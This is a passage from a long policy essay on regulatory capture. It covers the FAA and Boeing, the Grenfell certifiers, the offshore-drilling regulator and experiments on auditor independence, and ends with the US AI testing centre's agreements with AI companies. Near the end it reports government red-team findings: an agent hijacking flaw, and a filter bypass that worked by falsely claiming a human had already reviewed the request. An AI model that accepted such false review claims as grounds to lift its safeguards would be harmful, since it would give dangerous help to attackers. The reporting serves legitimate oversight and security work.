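The committee blamed the crashes on faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness among its managers, and grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA, which it called "the pernicious result of regulatory capture". Republicans on the committee called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*.

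Carpenter and Moss would ask whether the industry acted to weaken oversight. Some evidence suggests it did. In 2012 an FAA manager and a Boeing employee co-chaired a committee on reforming certification, and the FAA drew on the committee's recommendations when it expanded delegation. But Congress had told the FAA to work with the industry, and manufacturers could sincerely argue that delegation made better use of scarce engineers. The House committee shows convincingly that the FAA depended on Boeing and often deferred to it, but has thinner evidence that Boeing deliberately weakened the oversight system.

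Deception by Boeing explains part of what happened. In January 2021 the company admitted to the Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training about MCAS. A strict regulator can also be deceived, but delegation made the concealment easier to sustain. The FAA would have had a better chance of discovering the truth if its own engineers had examined the software closely.

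Lack of staff is also a strong explanation, since 24 engineers could hardly check the work of 1,500 people. But it doesn't explain why managers overruled the engineers they had. Weak penalties may also have mattered. In 2015 the FAA settled 13 investigations of Boeing for $12 million, with up to $24 million more if the company broke the agreement. Boeing had earned over $80 billion in gross profit since 2010.

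The best defence of delegation is that American airlines carried billions of passengers from 2010 to 2018 with one passenger death, while manufacturers were doing most of the certification work. But most of the aircraft those airlines flew came from designs that the FAA had certified before the new system took full effect. Boeing developed the 787 and the MAX under that system, and the FAA had to ground both, the 787 in 2013 because its batteries caught fire. During certification, an FAA engineer had proposed a steel container for those batteries, but FAA managers left the decision to Boeing's representatives, who decided it wasn't needed.

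### Delegation after the 2020 law

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Makers of large airliners must now tell the FAA about any system that can move the flight controls without a command from the pilots. The FAA approves each new representative at these companies and provides advisers for the representatives to consult. The law also bars managers from interfering with the representatives' work for the agency. These rules would have made MCAS much harder to hide.

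Boeing still pays the representatives, however. An expert panel set up under the law reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation against them, but that managers could still retaliate, for instance through pay. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of about $3.1 million against the company. Among other things, the agency alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a representative to sign off a 737 MAX to meet a delivery schedule, after the representative had found that the aircraft did not meet the standards.

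Even after all this, the FAA still delegates work to Boeing, and in 2025 it renewed the company's authorisation for three years, until mid-2028. In 2019 the FAA had taken away Boeing's power to issue the final safety certificate for each new MAX, and in 2022 it did the same for each new 787. In late September 2025 it gave back part of that power, with Boeing's staff and the FAA's inspectors issuing certificates in alternate weeks. Their results can now be compared, and if the FAA's inspectors regularly find more defects than Boeing's staff do on aircraft from the same production line, Boeing's staff are probably missing some.

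### Grenfell: inspectors and certifiers with customers

On 14 June 2017 a fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, and killed 72 people. During a recent refurbishment, contractors had covered the building with plastic-cored cladding panels and put combustible insulation behind them. The public inquiry's Phase 2 report, published in September 2024, examined why nobody had stopped the contractors.

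Two kinds of checks should have helped. Building control officers inspect construction work and decide whether it meets the regulations. Since the 1980s, developers in England had been able to choose between the local council's officers and a private "approved inspector", so the two competed for work. Manufacturers also paid commercial bodies to test and certify their products. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry found that these certificates had become a "powerful marketing tool", because buyers took them as independent assurance.

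The council of Kensington and Chelsea handled building control for Grenfell Tower. Its officers failed to examine the choice of materials properly and certified the finished work. The surveyor responsible told the inquiry that he had been handling more than 100 projects at once. He had far too much to do, like the mine inspectors at Pike River, so competition for customers is not the obvious explanation for these failures.

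The case against treating firms as customers is stronger for the certifiers. LABC, which represents councils' building control departments, issued certificates for two insulation products, Celotex RS5000 and Kingspan K15. The certificates included misleading statements about how the products behaved in fire, according to a summary of the findings by the law firm Beale & Co. LABC did not apply its procedures rigorously, which left it open to manipulation, and the officers who assessed the products knew too little to judge them. In an email the inquiry published, a Kingspan manager boasted of sending an official all the fire test data he could.

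An LABC certificate was especially valuable to a manufacturer because building control officers across the country had reason to trust a certificate from their own organisation. A weak check by one official could therefore give hundreds of others false assurance and lead them to relax their own checks.

The British Board of Agrément (BBA) certified K15 and the cladding panels, Reynobond 55 PE. The inquiry concluded that the BBA had failed to manage the conflict between its commercial need to attract customers and the need to investigate products rigorously for the people who relied on its certificates. Scottish Construction Now's *Grenfell* quotes the inquiry's view that this was the "underlying problem", and its findings that BBA staff lacked competence and technical expertise.

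The Building Research Establishment (BRE), the government's building science centre until its privatisation in 1997, tested how walls behaved in fire. In a 2014 test there, Celotex hid fire-resistant boards in the wall to help it pass, and BRE's report did not mention them. The Grenfell inquiry concluded that BRE had "sacrificed rigorous application of principle to its commercial interests", according to Inside Housing's *Failed by incompetence, calculated dishonesty and greed*.

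The National House Building Council (NHBC), the largest private provider of building control, did not inspect Grenfell, but it knew that builders were putting combustible insulation on many other tall buildings. According to the inquiry, it did not want to upset its customers and the wider industry by revealing how common this was. The inquiry concluded that the NHBC had not kept its building control work free of commercial pressures, and that competition gave councils a similar conflict of interest.

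### Dishonest manufacturers and weak guidance

The inquiry called the manufacturers' "systematic dishonesty" a very significant reason why the dangerous materials were on the tower. The manufacturers arguably deserve more blame than the certifiers, but detecting false claims was a large part of a certifier's job. The inquiry said the manufacturers' strategies had worked largely because of the BBA's incompetence and "an ingrained willingness to accommodate customers instead of insisting on high standards".

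A certifier's incompetence is hard to separate from its desire to please customers. A manufacturer that only wants a certificate gains nothing when the certifier hires a better fire engineer, and may take its business elsewhere. A certifier that depends on such manufacturers has little commercial reason to pay for expertise. But council officers also lacked knowledge, and weak public funding could cause that without any competition for customers. The inquiry's evidence isn't enough to establish how much the source of the money mattered. Researchers have tested this more directly in experiments on who pays the auditor.

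The government's guidance on fire safety was also unclear, and ministers and officials had missed warnings about it for years. Clearer guidance would have made it harder for manufacturers to present combustible products as suitable for tall buildings, and easier for a poorly trained officer to refuse them. It would have done less to stop certifiers from accepting false test results.

### What has changed since the fire

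The largest change came before the inquiry's final report, when the Building Safety Act 2022 created the Building Safety Regulator. Since October 2023, the regulator has been in charge of building control for tall blocks of flats in England. Developers of these blocks can no longer choose who inspects them, though developers of most other buildings still can. The inquiry recommended that an independent panel consider whether anyone with a commercial interest should do building control, and the government set up the panel. LABC said that it "is not the same organisation as it was" and had begun reforming before the inquiry started, according to Designing Buildings' *Industry responds to the final Grenfell inquiry report*.

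The inquiry also wanted a single construction regulator that would, among other things, test and certify products. The UK government's *Progress report*, updated in January 2026, accepts the single regulator in principle and describes the work as in progress. Later that month, the Building Safety Regulator moved from the Health and Safety Executive to a new body, as a step towards the single regulator. But the government refuses to let the regulator certify products, because this "would create a new conflict of interest within the regulator". It plans to supervise the private certifiers more closely instead.

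The government has a point, because a regulator that had certified a type of insulation would have to admit its own mistake before banning it. But under private certification, manufacturers still choose and pay the people who judge their products, which is the conflict of interest the inquiry found at the BBA. Much will depend on whether the new supervisors repeat some of the tests themselves or mainly check the certifiers' paperwork.

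### The oil agency with two jobs

On 20 April 2010, gas from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig and killed 11 workers. Oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. The Minerals Management Service (MMS), an agency of the US Interior Department, oversaw the safety of offshore drilling. It also leased areas of the seabed to oil companies and collected their payments to the government. It therefore had a dual mandate to promote the industry and police its safety.

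The Interior Department created the MMS in 1982 after a commission found that the previous agency could not collect royalties effectively, according to *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian*. Brian's organisation, the Project On Government Oversight, had published five reports on the MMS since 1995, but even these critics had written mainly about lost royalties.

A presidential commission led by former senator Bob Graham and former Environmental Protection Agency head William Reilly investigated the blowout. It concluded that the MMS had from the start "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling", which conflicted with its duty to make drilling safe, according to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*. Graham said the conflict had "consistently led to revenue trumping safety" and that the regulators were "consistently outmatched", ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions*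 reported.

A dual mandate can weaken safety even if officials are honest and no firm pressures them. Suppose the ministry that inspects a solvent warehouse also owns the building and receives $10,000 a week in rent. If the inspector closes it for a week because the vapour alarm is broken, her ministry loses $10,000. Its accounts will show that loss but not the explosion she may have prevented. The Minerals Management Service (MMS) had billions of dollars a year at stake, and delays in drilling usually delayed royalties.

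The MMS's rules had large gaps. On the Deepwater Horizon, the crew misread the result of a negative-pressure test, in which workers reduce the pressure inside a nearly finished well and watch whether oil or gas leaks in past the cement. The agency didn't require this test or specify how to do it, and it had no detailed requirements for testing the cement. In 1991 it had proposed that every drilling company have a plan for managing its safety risks, but the industry resisted, and almost 20 years later the agency still hadn't made these plans compulsory.

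The commission told the House Committee on Natural Resources that the immediate causes were mistakes by BP and its contractors Halliburton and Transocean. Better oversight might have caught some of these mistakes, but the MMS was poorly equipped to provide it. The agency's funding stayed flat for two decades while deepwater drilling grew dramatically, according to a summary of the commission's findings by ARCUS, an Arctic research consortium. The commission did not blame the agency alone, because the industry, members of Congress and several administrations had opposed or failed to support stricter rules and more funding.

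An agency devoted solely to safety would have faced the same budget and the same opponents. The dual mandate probably made the shortage of money and the gaps in the rules worse, since nobody at the top of the MMS was responsible for safety alone. But the evidence for those two problems is more direct than the evidence that officials chose revenue over safety in any particular decision at Macondo. In May 2010 the department's inspector general also reported that inspectors in one Louisiana office had accepted sports tickets and hunting trips from companies, and that one had inspected a company's platforms while negotiating a job with it.

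### Breaking up the agency

Soon after the blowout, the interior secretary, Ken Salazar, replaced the MMS with a temporary body and began to divide up its duties. In October 2010 a separate office took over collecting revenue. A year later the rest split into a bureau that managed leasing and a bureau that enforced safety.

Graham and Reilly had objected to the temporary body because its divisions still answered to the same senior official. The later split moved revenue collection to another part of the department, but leasing and safety still shared a superior. The commission had wanted an independent safety agency within the department, with a director whose fixed term would make them harder for politicians to remove. A safety chief who reports to the person in charge of leasing may still hear that a delay is costing money.

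Removing a dual mandate also does not guarantee strict oversight. Congress took the promotion of aviation out of the FAA's main mission in 1996, but the agency still came to treat airlines as customers and to rely on Boeing to check its own aircraft.

### Mechanisms, evidence and rival explanations

| Case | Mechanism | Best evidence for it | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA and Boeing | Delegated certification | Boeing's representatives knew about problems with MCAS and did not tell the FAA | Boeing deceived the FAA, which had 24 engineers to oversee 1,500 representatives |
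| FAA and Southwest | Client-service culture | Inspectors testified that the Customer Service Initiative made airlines seem like customers | Personal friendship, or hopes of a job at the airline |
| BBA, BRE and LABC | Certifiers that serve or depend on manufacturers | The inquiry found that the BBA accommodated customers and that BRE put commercial interests before rigour | Dishonest manufacturers and a lack of expertise |
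| NHBC and council building control | Competition for developers' business | The NHBC did not want to upset customers by revealing how common combustible insulation was | Unclear guidance and, at Grenfell itself, an overworked surveyor |
| MMS and offshore drilling | Dual mandate | The commission found that revenue consistently took priority over safety | Flat funding, gaps in the rules, and mistakes by BP and its contractors |

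## What studies have measured about close ties between overseers and firms

Investigators examined Pike River, Boeing, Grenfell and Deepwater Horizon because people had died, so these cases, like Warner and Pink's, can't show how often an overseer's closeness to firms does harm.

Suppose a country has 100 inspectorates, 80 friendly to firms and 20 strict, and each has a 10% chance of a disaster in the next ten years. There will be about ten disasters, eight of them under friendly inspectorates, so someone who reads the ten inquiry reports will find a friendly inspectorate in 80% of them. Now suppose friendliness doubles the risk to 20%. There will be about 18 disasters, 16 of them under friendly inspectorates, or 89%. The reports would look much the same in both cases, although friendliness raises the risk only in the second. To tell the cases apart, a reader would need to know how many inspectorates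 of each kind had no disaster.

Comparing firms that inspectors visit with firms they don't visit can also be misleading. Inspectors often go where injuries are already common, so the firms they visit can look more dangerous even if the visits help. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that standard comparisons of this kind can be highly inaccurate. The best remedy is to decide by lottery which kind of oversight each firm gets, because the two groups should then be otherwise alike.

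### Who chooses and pays the checker

The most informative experiment tested the arrangement that the Grenfell inquiry criticised, in which firms choose and pay the people who check them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that are likely to pollute heavily must file a yearly audit. Each factory hires a private auditor, who visits three times and measures pollutants in the factory's smoke and wastewater. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how the researchers worked with the state's environmental regulator to change this arrangement for about half of 473 factories, most of them textile plants, using a lottery to decide which half.

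Under the old system's rules, an auditor could not check the same factory for more than three years in a row and could lose its certification for a false report. But factories said they paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Duflo and colleagues concluded that auditors often did not take all the measurements.

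The researchers hired engineering colleges to repeat some of the measurements soon after the auditors' visits, to find out how much the factories really polluted. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. The auditors also put 73% of the factories at between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the colleges put only 19% there. A factory that narrowly passes attracts less attention than one that fails, and inventing a reading costs the auditor less than taking one.

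The new arrangement had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- The colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings without warning.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the colleges' earned more.

Under the old system, auditors passed about 29 more readings in every 100 than the colleges' measurements justified, compared with about five more under the new one. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the factories where they worked on the new terms. The reform therefore changed how auditors behaved, and did not merely attract more honest ones.

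The factories also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest factories made most of the cuts. This makes sense because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for factories far above the limits. In the year before the trial, it had cut off the water or electricity of about 10% of the factories in the study. Honest audits would probably have achieved much less if the regulator had usually ignored them.

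The trial tested all four changes as a package, so it can't show whether it matters more who chooses the auditor or who pays it. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor with a fixed fee could still take a bribe if nobody repeated the measurements, and repeating them would do less if a reputation for leniency still attracted clients. They have some evidence, though not from the random assignment, that the accuracy bonus helped. The trial also lasted only two years, and roughly 30% of the factories filed no audit in a given year under either system.

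### Whether inspections work at all

A softer inspectorate would do extra harm only if inspections work in the first place. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 Californian workplaces picked at random for safety inspections with 409 similar workplaces that were not picked. After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.5% and their cost by 26%, according to the Department of Labor's review of the study, which has the same title. The inspections had no detectable effect on sales, employment or firms' survival.

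The department rates this as only "moderate" evidence of cause and effect. The researchers did not have the list from which the inspectors drew names, so they chose similar firms for comparison themselves. Some of these may have been firms that the lottery picked but the inspectors chose to skip.

The same team later studied a federal programme that used a lottery to choose which dangerous workplaces to inspect. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the work, covers 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010. Over the year of the inspection and the next three, workplaces picked by the lottery had 3% fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work than those not picked. If inspections did nothing, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time, so the result narrowly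 misses the usual 5% standard.

Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, report a larger effect from the programme, with each inspection leading to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, a fall of 9%. The 3% figure probably understates the effect of a visit, because inspectors never reached about 20% of the workplaces that the lottery picked, and within three years they visited 24% of those it had passed over. Johnson and colleagues also estimate that the agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces better. A lottery makes the effect of inspections easier to measure, but it sends some inspectors to workplaces where they can prevent few injuries.

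These studies compare a visit from an inspector with no visit. They suggest that inspections prevent some injuries, so more people will probably get hurt if a regulator stops inspecting properly. They don't show how much of the benefit disappears when the inspector still comes but is too accommodating. None of them randomly assigned workplaces to an inspector who also gave advice or one who only enforced the rules, which would be the most direct test of facilitation.

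### Fees and deadlines for new drugs

In the United States, a company needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can sell a new drug. Since 1992, drug companies have paid the agency fees in return for quicker decisions. The FDA promised to decide on 90% of applications within six months for urgently needed drugs and within 12 months (10 since 1997) for ordinary ones. By 2008 the fees covered about half of the $680 million the agency was spending on reviewing new drugs, and it risked losing some of this money if it missed the deadlines.

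The arrangement resembles client service in that the firms pay and the agency's speed counts as success. But a drug company could not take its application to a more lenient American regulator, as a factory in Gujarat could by hiring a different auditor. The fees also let the FDA hire more reviewers. Their main danger was that they gave the agency a financial reason to finish on time, even when a reviewer still had questions.

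Daniel Carpenter, one of the two scholars behind the test for regulatory capture, has studied whether the FDA's review deadlines affected safety. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) first looked at when the FDA approved 1,034 drugs between 1950 and 2008. Once the agency had a six-month deadline for urgent drugs, a drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. The approval rate fell sharply after the sixth month, and there was no such peak before the deadlines existed.

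Carpenter and colleagues followed 337 drugs after their approval. Drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before its deadline had about 6.9 times the odds of later leaving the market for safety reasons, compared with other drugs. They had about 3.3 times the odds of later receiving a new "black-box" warning, the strongest kind on an American drug label. Evidence from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that reviewers near the deadline may have had too little time for final discussions about a drug's risks and how to explain them to doctors.

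Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn published an earlier version of this research in March 2008. It found safety problems in 14% of the drugs approved close to the deadline and 3% of the others. The FDA disputed the study and pointed out mistakes in the data. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, Carpenter admitted to missing four or five black-box warnings but said that the FDA's own records were missing "a whole bunch". The corrected figures were 15% of 88 drugs and 5% of 226, or about 13 and 11 drugs, so reclassifying even a few could change the result considerably.

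The FDA's own count also showed somewhat more withdrawals among drugs approved just before the deadline, but the difference was not statistically significant, according to CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*. Janet Woodcock, the agency's drug chief, said the FDA would not approve a drug before it was ready. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli later reanalysed the 2012 study, correcting what they considered errors and accounting for other differences between the drugs, and found no robust or significant link between the deadlines and safety. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so he had some reason to defend the agency, but the agency had been right about some of the earlier mistakes.

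Hard cases also complicate Carpenter's interpretation. A drug with worrying trial results may take longer to review, and so be more likely to reach the deadline, and it may also be more likely to cause trouble later even if nobody rushed the decision. Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for the disease, the urgency of the application and the number of earlier drugs for the same disease, but such adjustments are less reliable than random assignment.

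Deadlines that no law imposes provide better evidence that haste matters. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021) found that drug approvals surge in December, at the ends of months and before major national holidays. In their data from the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, 18.64% of approvals came in December, compared with the 8.5% expected if approvals were spread evenly over the year. Drugs approved in these surges later had significantly more harmful effects, including hospital stays and deaths. Cohen and colleagues think that officials were rushing to finish pending work and so checked less carefully.

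This study also lacks random assignment, but it found the same pattern around several kinds of date, which is harder to explain by hard cases alone. It also suggests that haste can make a regulator careless even when no fee is at stake. If so, a regulator that stopped charging firms could still have the problem if it judged its staff by how many cases they closed. The department that oversaw Pike River tracked the percentage of investigations it completed within five months.

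*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, published in January 2026, followed 52 cancer drugs that the FDA had approved through a faster route between 2011 and 2020. Of these, 36 (69%) were later subject to some safety action, usually a new warning, and two left the market for safety reasons. These figures don't show whether faster approval led to more safety problems, because they include no comparable drugs that went through the normal process. Cancer drugs are often toxic, and new warnings might be just as common among those that the FDA took longer to approve.

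### Did faster review save more lives than it cost?

Slow approval also harms people, because patients may die while waiting for a drug that works. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* that the fee programme's quicker approvals saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They also estimated that drugs approved under the programme and later withdrawn for safety reasons caused a loss of at most about 56,000 years of life. They called this figure an "extreme upper bound", because it blamed the programme for every withdrawn drug and assumed that none of these drugs had helped anyone.

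If these estimates are right, the programme did far more good than harm, even if Carpenter is right that deadlines led to some bad decisions. A regulator that works quickly and takes money from firms can still be better for the public than a slow one with no ties to them, and critics of facilitation have to take that into account.

But the upper bound was probably too low. It relied on side effects that patients, doctors and manufacturers had chosen to report to the FDA, and people do not report most side effects. The largest gap between estimates is for Vioxx, an arthritis drug that the FDA approved in 1999 and its maker withdrew in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. Philipson and colleagues put the deaths it caused at 1,349. Graham and colleagues (2005) compared patients who took Vioxx with patients who took similar drugs, and estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000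 serious heart attacks in the United States, of which 44% would have been fatal.

That would mean between about 39,000 and 62,000 deaths. Philipson and colleagues assumed that each such death meant 16.2 lost years of life, so the loss from this one drug would be roughly 630,000 to 1,000,000 years. Even the lower figure is twice their highest estimate of the years of life saved by the whole programme.

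An FDA official dismissed Graham's estimate of the deaths from Vioxx as the product of a mathematical model, and the FDA might have approved the drug even without the fees or deadlines. On these figures, and ignoring other drugs, the programme's benefits would exceed its harms if its share of the blame for those deaths was below 14% under the least favourable combination of estimates, or below 49% under the most favourable. Nobody knows what its share was, so the programme's estimated net effect depends heavily on how one judges the approval of Vioxx.

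### Sympathetic inspectors and future jobs

Few studies of overseers' attitudes toward firms, or of the jobs they hold before and after overseeing them, use random assignment. Much of the worry about the "revolving door", the movement of people between regulators and industry, has rested on "more innuendo than empirical evidence", according to Chicago Booth's *Should We Stop the Revolving Door*.

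*In and Out of the Revolving Door* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1992) was an early attempt to measure such influences, using data from Australian nursing home inspectors. It found that what people call capture was three separate attitudes: identifying with the industry, sympathising with the particular problems that homes had in meeting the standards, and being reluctant to be tough. An inspector could have one of these without the others.

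Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to favour less toughness. A past career in the industry did not predict the other two attitudes, but hoping for a future job there did. Neither attitudes nor careers explained much about how tough inspectors were in practice. Makkai and Braithwaite concluded that capture depends mainly on an inspector's situation, and that limits on hiring to and from the industry are a flawed remedy.

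In the Gujarat trial, the same audit firms reported differently when their terms of work changed, which supports the idea that auditors' situation affects what they report. But comparing inspectors within one agency can't reveal an influence that affects them all. If every inspector follows a policy of never issuing notices, they will all have the same enforcement record, whatever they think of the industry. At Pike River, Firmin and Poynter both worked under a policy of preferring agreements.

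Makkai and Braithwaite also found that tougher inspectors were more likely to leave the agency. An agency could become softer this way even if no inspector changed their views. Suppose 20% of tough inspectors and 10% of soft ones leave each year, and half of all recruits are tough. The agency will drift towards having one tough inspector for every two soft ones.

Other results from the same industry favour cooperation. *Trust and Compliance* (Braithwaite, 1994) used government inspections of 410 Australian nursing homes in 1987 and interviews with their directors. Homes whose inspectors showed trust were more likely to improve their compliance. Inspectors also intervened more when a home was untrustworthy and at risk of slipping into poor care, as responsive regulation recommends. It is hard to know whether trust caused the improvement, since inspectors may have trusted the homes that were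 already going to improve. But the study is evidence against the idea that a good relationship usually makes oversight worse.

The prospect of a job in industry can make people who assess firms' products more careful. Elisabeth Kempf's *The Job Rating Game* (2020) examined analysts at credit rating agencies, who judge how likely a debt is to be repaid. These analysts sometimes go on to work for the investment banks whose securities they rated. Kempf found that these job prospects strengthened the analysts' incentive to rate accurately. A bank that wants skilled recruits can check how accurate an analyst's past ratings were.

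This reasoning works less well for safety. An inaccurate credit rating often becomes obvious within a few years, but no one sees an explosion that an inspector prevents. Future employers would therefore have little reason to reward the inspector for accuracy, and some reason to reward her for being accommodating.

Regulatory capture doesn't require an agreement between the firm and the official. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, argue that officials can learn what the industry rewards by watching whom it hires. Investigators looking for a corrupt deal would find no evidence because there was no deal. This is a theory rather than a measurement, and they caution that closing the revolving door can also have drawbacks.

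### Why none of this measures rare catastrophes

The evidence is strongest on how checkers are chosen and paid. Only the Gujarat trial randomly varied how close checkers were to firms, and the effect was large. The evidence that deadlines make approvals less safe is decent but disputed. The effect of fees depends on what the regulator must do to keep them and whether the firm can go elsewhere. Friendly attitudes and past jobs in industry have a small measured effect on enforcement, while the prospect of a future job there may make a checker stricter or more lenient.

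All of these studies counted things that happen often, such as polluted smoke, injuries at work and warnings on drug labels. Mine explosions are too rare for a similar experiment to be practical. Suppose that strict inspection halves the chance of an explosion at a mine from 1% a year to 0.5%. Researchers would need about 4,700 years of mining under each kind of inspection to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual standard of evidence. The experiment would take more than 1,000 years in New Zealand's eight underground coal mines.

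Averages can also mislead when harm is concentrated in a few events. The drug Vioxx is the closest these studies come to a catastrophe, and it was enough to reverse the apparent result of a whole programme. Researchers could detect its effects because millions of people took it and others took similar drugs. A mine explosion gives researchers only one event to study, and only after the harm is done.

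The Gujarat trial measured whether the checkers' reports were true as well as how much the factories polluted, which makes it more useful for rare dangers than its subject suggests. A regulator can test reports this way wherever someone independent can repeat the measurements. At Pike River, a second team with its own instruments could have compared gas readings with what the inspectors believed about the mine, without waiting for an explosion.

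## The US testing centre and the AI companies

CAISSI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, runs its own tests on AI companies' models, so the government has a separate team to check what the companies tell it. The mine inspectors at Pike River had no such team. But the companies decide whether to give CAISSI their unreleased models, and in June 2026 White House officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its assessments.

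### Three names in three years

The centre began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he said in a Department of Commerce statement. The institute had no regulatory powers, so it is unclear whom it had limited.

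The centre's third name, CAISSI, followed an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. According to the Department of Commerce, the order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout the executive branch. Anthropic's researchers still called the centre CAISI in a post that day, but Reuters was using the new name by 12 October, so the name changed between those dates.

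The change of 2025 mattered more, because it made the centre "industry's primary point of contact" in the US government for testing and research on commercial AI. NIST, the standards agency that houses the centre, now lists six duties for it:

- write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry develop voluntary standards;
- make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for risks to national security;
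- compare American and rival countries' systems, and track how widely people adopt foreign ones;
- look for backdoors and other hidden behaviour in rival countries' systems;
- work with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies on methods and tests;
- represent the United States abroad "to guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies", and help ensure American "dominance" of international standards.

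The last of these comes close to a dual mandate. Suppose the centre privately finds that an American model is very good at breaking into hospital networks, and a foreign government then proposes requiring developers to test for that ability. The centre's testers would have the best evidence for the rule, but its diplomats would be instructed to resist burdens on American firms. The word "unnecessary" arguably leaves the centre free to support a rule that its own tests justify, but the people who decide what is necessary work in a department whose main mission is economic growth.

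The conflict is milder than the one at the Minerals Management Service, because CAISI gets its money from the government and loses no revenue by testing strictly.

### What the companies agreed to

OpenAI and Anthropic made the first agreements in August 2024, and the centre later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. On 5 May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* is the fullest official description of these agreements.

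A test begins when a developer gives the centre access to a model, before or after its release. The developer often supplies a version with its safeguards reduced or removed. With the safeguards on, a model might refuse to write an attack on a power company's software, which would show that the safeguards worked on that occasion but not whether the model could write the attack. That ability matters if a criminal gets around the safeguards or steals the model.

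Staff from other agencies can take part in the tests, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. Some of the work can take place on classified systems. Companies have reason to value this, because they cannot easily find out for themselves which of a model's abilities would worry an intelligence agency.

The centre cannot make a developer act on its test results. NIST describes the outcome of testing as information-sharing and "voluntary product improvements", and mentions no deadline for fixing problems and no way to delay a release. If the centre finds that a model can help someone make a chemical weapon, the developer decides what to do about it, unless another part of the government steps in.

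NIST's description also leaves out several details that would help an outsider judge how independent the tests are, including how many days the centre has with a model before release, who may publish the results, whether a company can see or change a report first, and how the renegotiation changed the two older agreements. Later in May, the Department of Commerce removed without explanation a section of its website about the three new agreements, according to Transformer's July 2026 analysis, *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

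The government can put some pressure on companies as a buyer. According to NIST's list of the centre's publications, the centre has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, to help evaluate AI systems that agencies may buy. A company whose model did poorly could lose a sale, but the result would not keep the model off the market.

### What the tests have achieved

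By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. The total doesn't show how many evaluations found a serious problem, or how often a company changed a model as a result.

The best public evidence of the centre's results is from September 2025, when NIST announced that OpenAI and Anthropic had improved their security because of the centre's work with its British counterpart. OpenAI wrote that the centre had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses the web and uses software on a person's behalf. An attacker could have combined the flaws to take control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

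Anthropic reported that government testers had got past early versions of the filters meant to stop models such as Claude Opus 4 from giving dangerous help. One method was to falsely claim in a request that a human had already reviewed it, and Anthropic fixed that weakness too.

These are real safety gains, and they came from a friendly relationship. A company that expected a fine or a scandal might have given the testers less help. But both companies chose to publish these examples, and a company has less reason to describe a flaw it chose not to fix. The repairs also suited everyone involved. Neither company described the harder case of a danger it could remove only by delaying a profitable launch.

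The American centre's more recent results are harder to find. Transformer pointed out that OpenAI's published safety documents for its GPT-5.6 model and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several weaknesses that the British institute found but none that the American centre found. The centre may have found weaknesses that the companies did not credit to it or that are classified. It may also have done less, since it has far fewer people and much less money than the British institute.

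The US centre has about $15 million for 2026, with $10 million from Congress and the rest from half of a two-year $10 million loan from a government technology fund. The British institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. Transformer nevertheless describes the American team as widely considered one of the strongest technical groups in Washington. Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, used to lead OpenAI's work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend.

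### Reports on Chinese models and American ones

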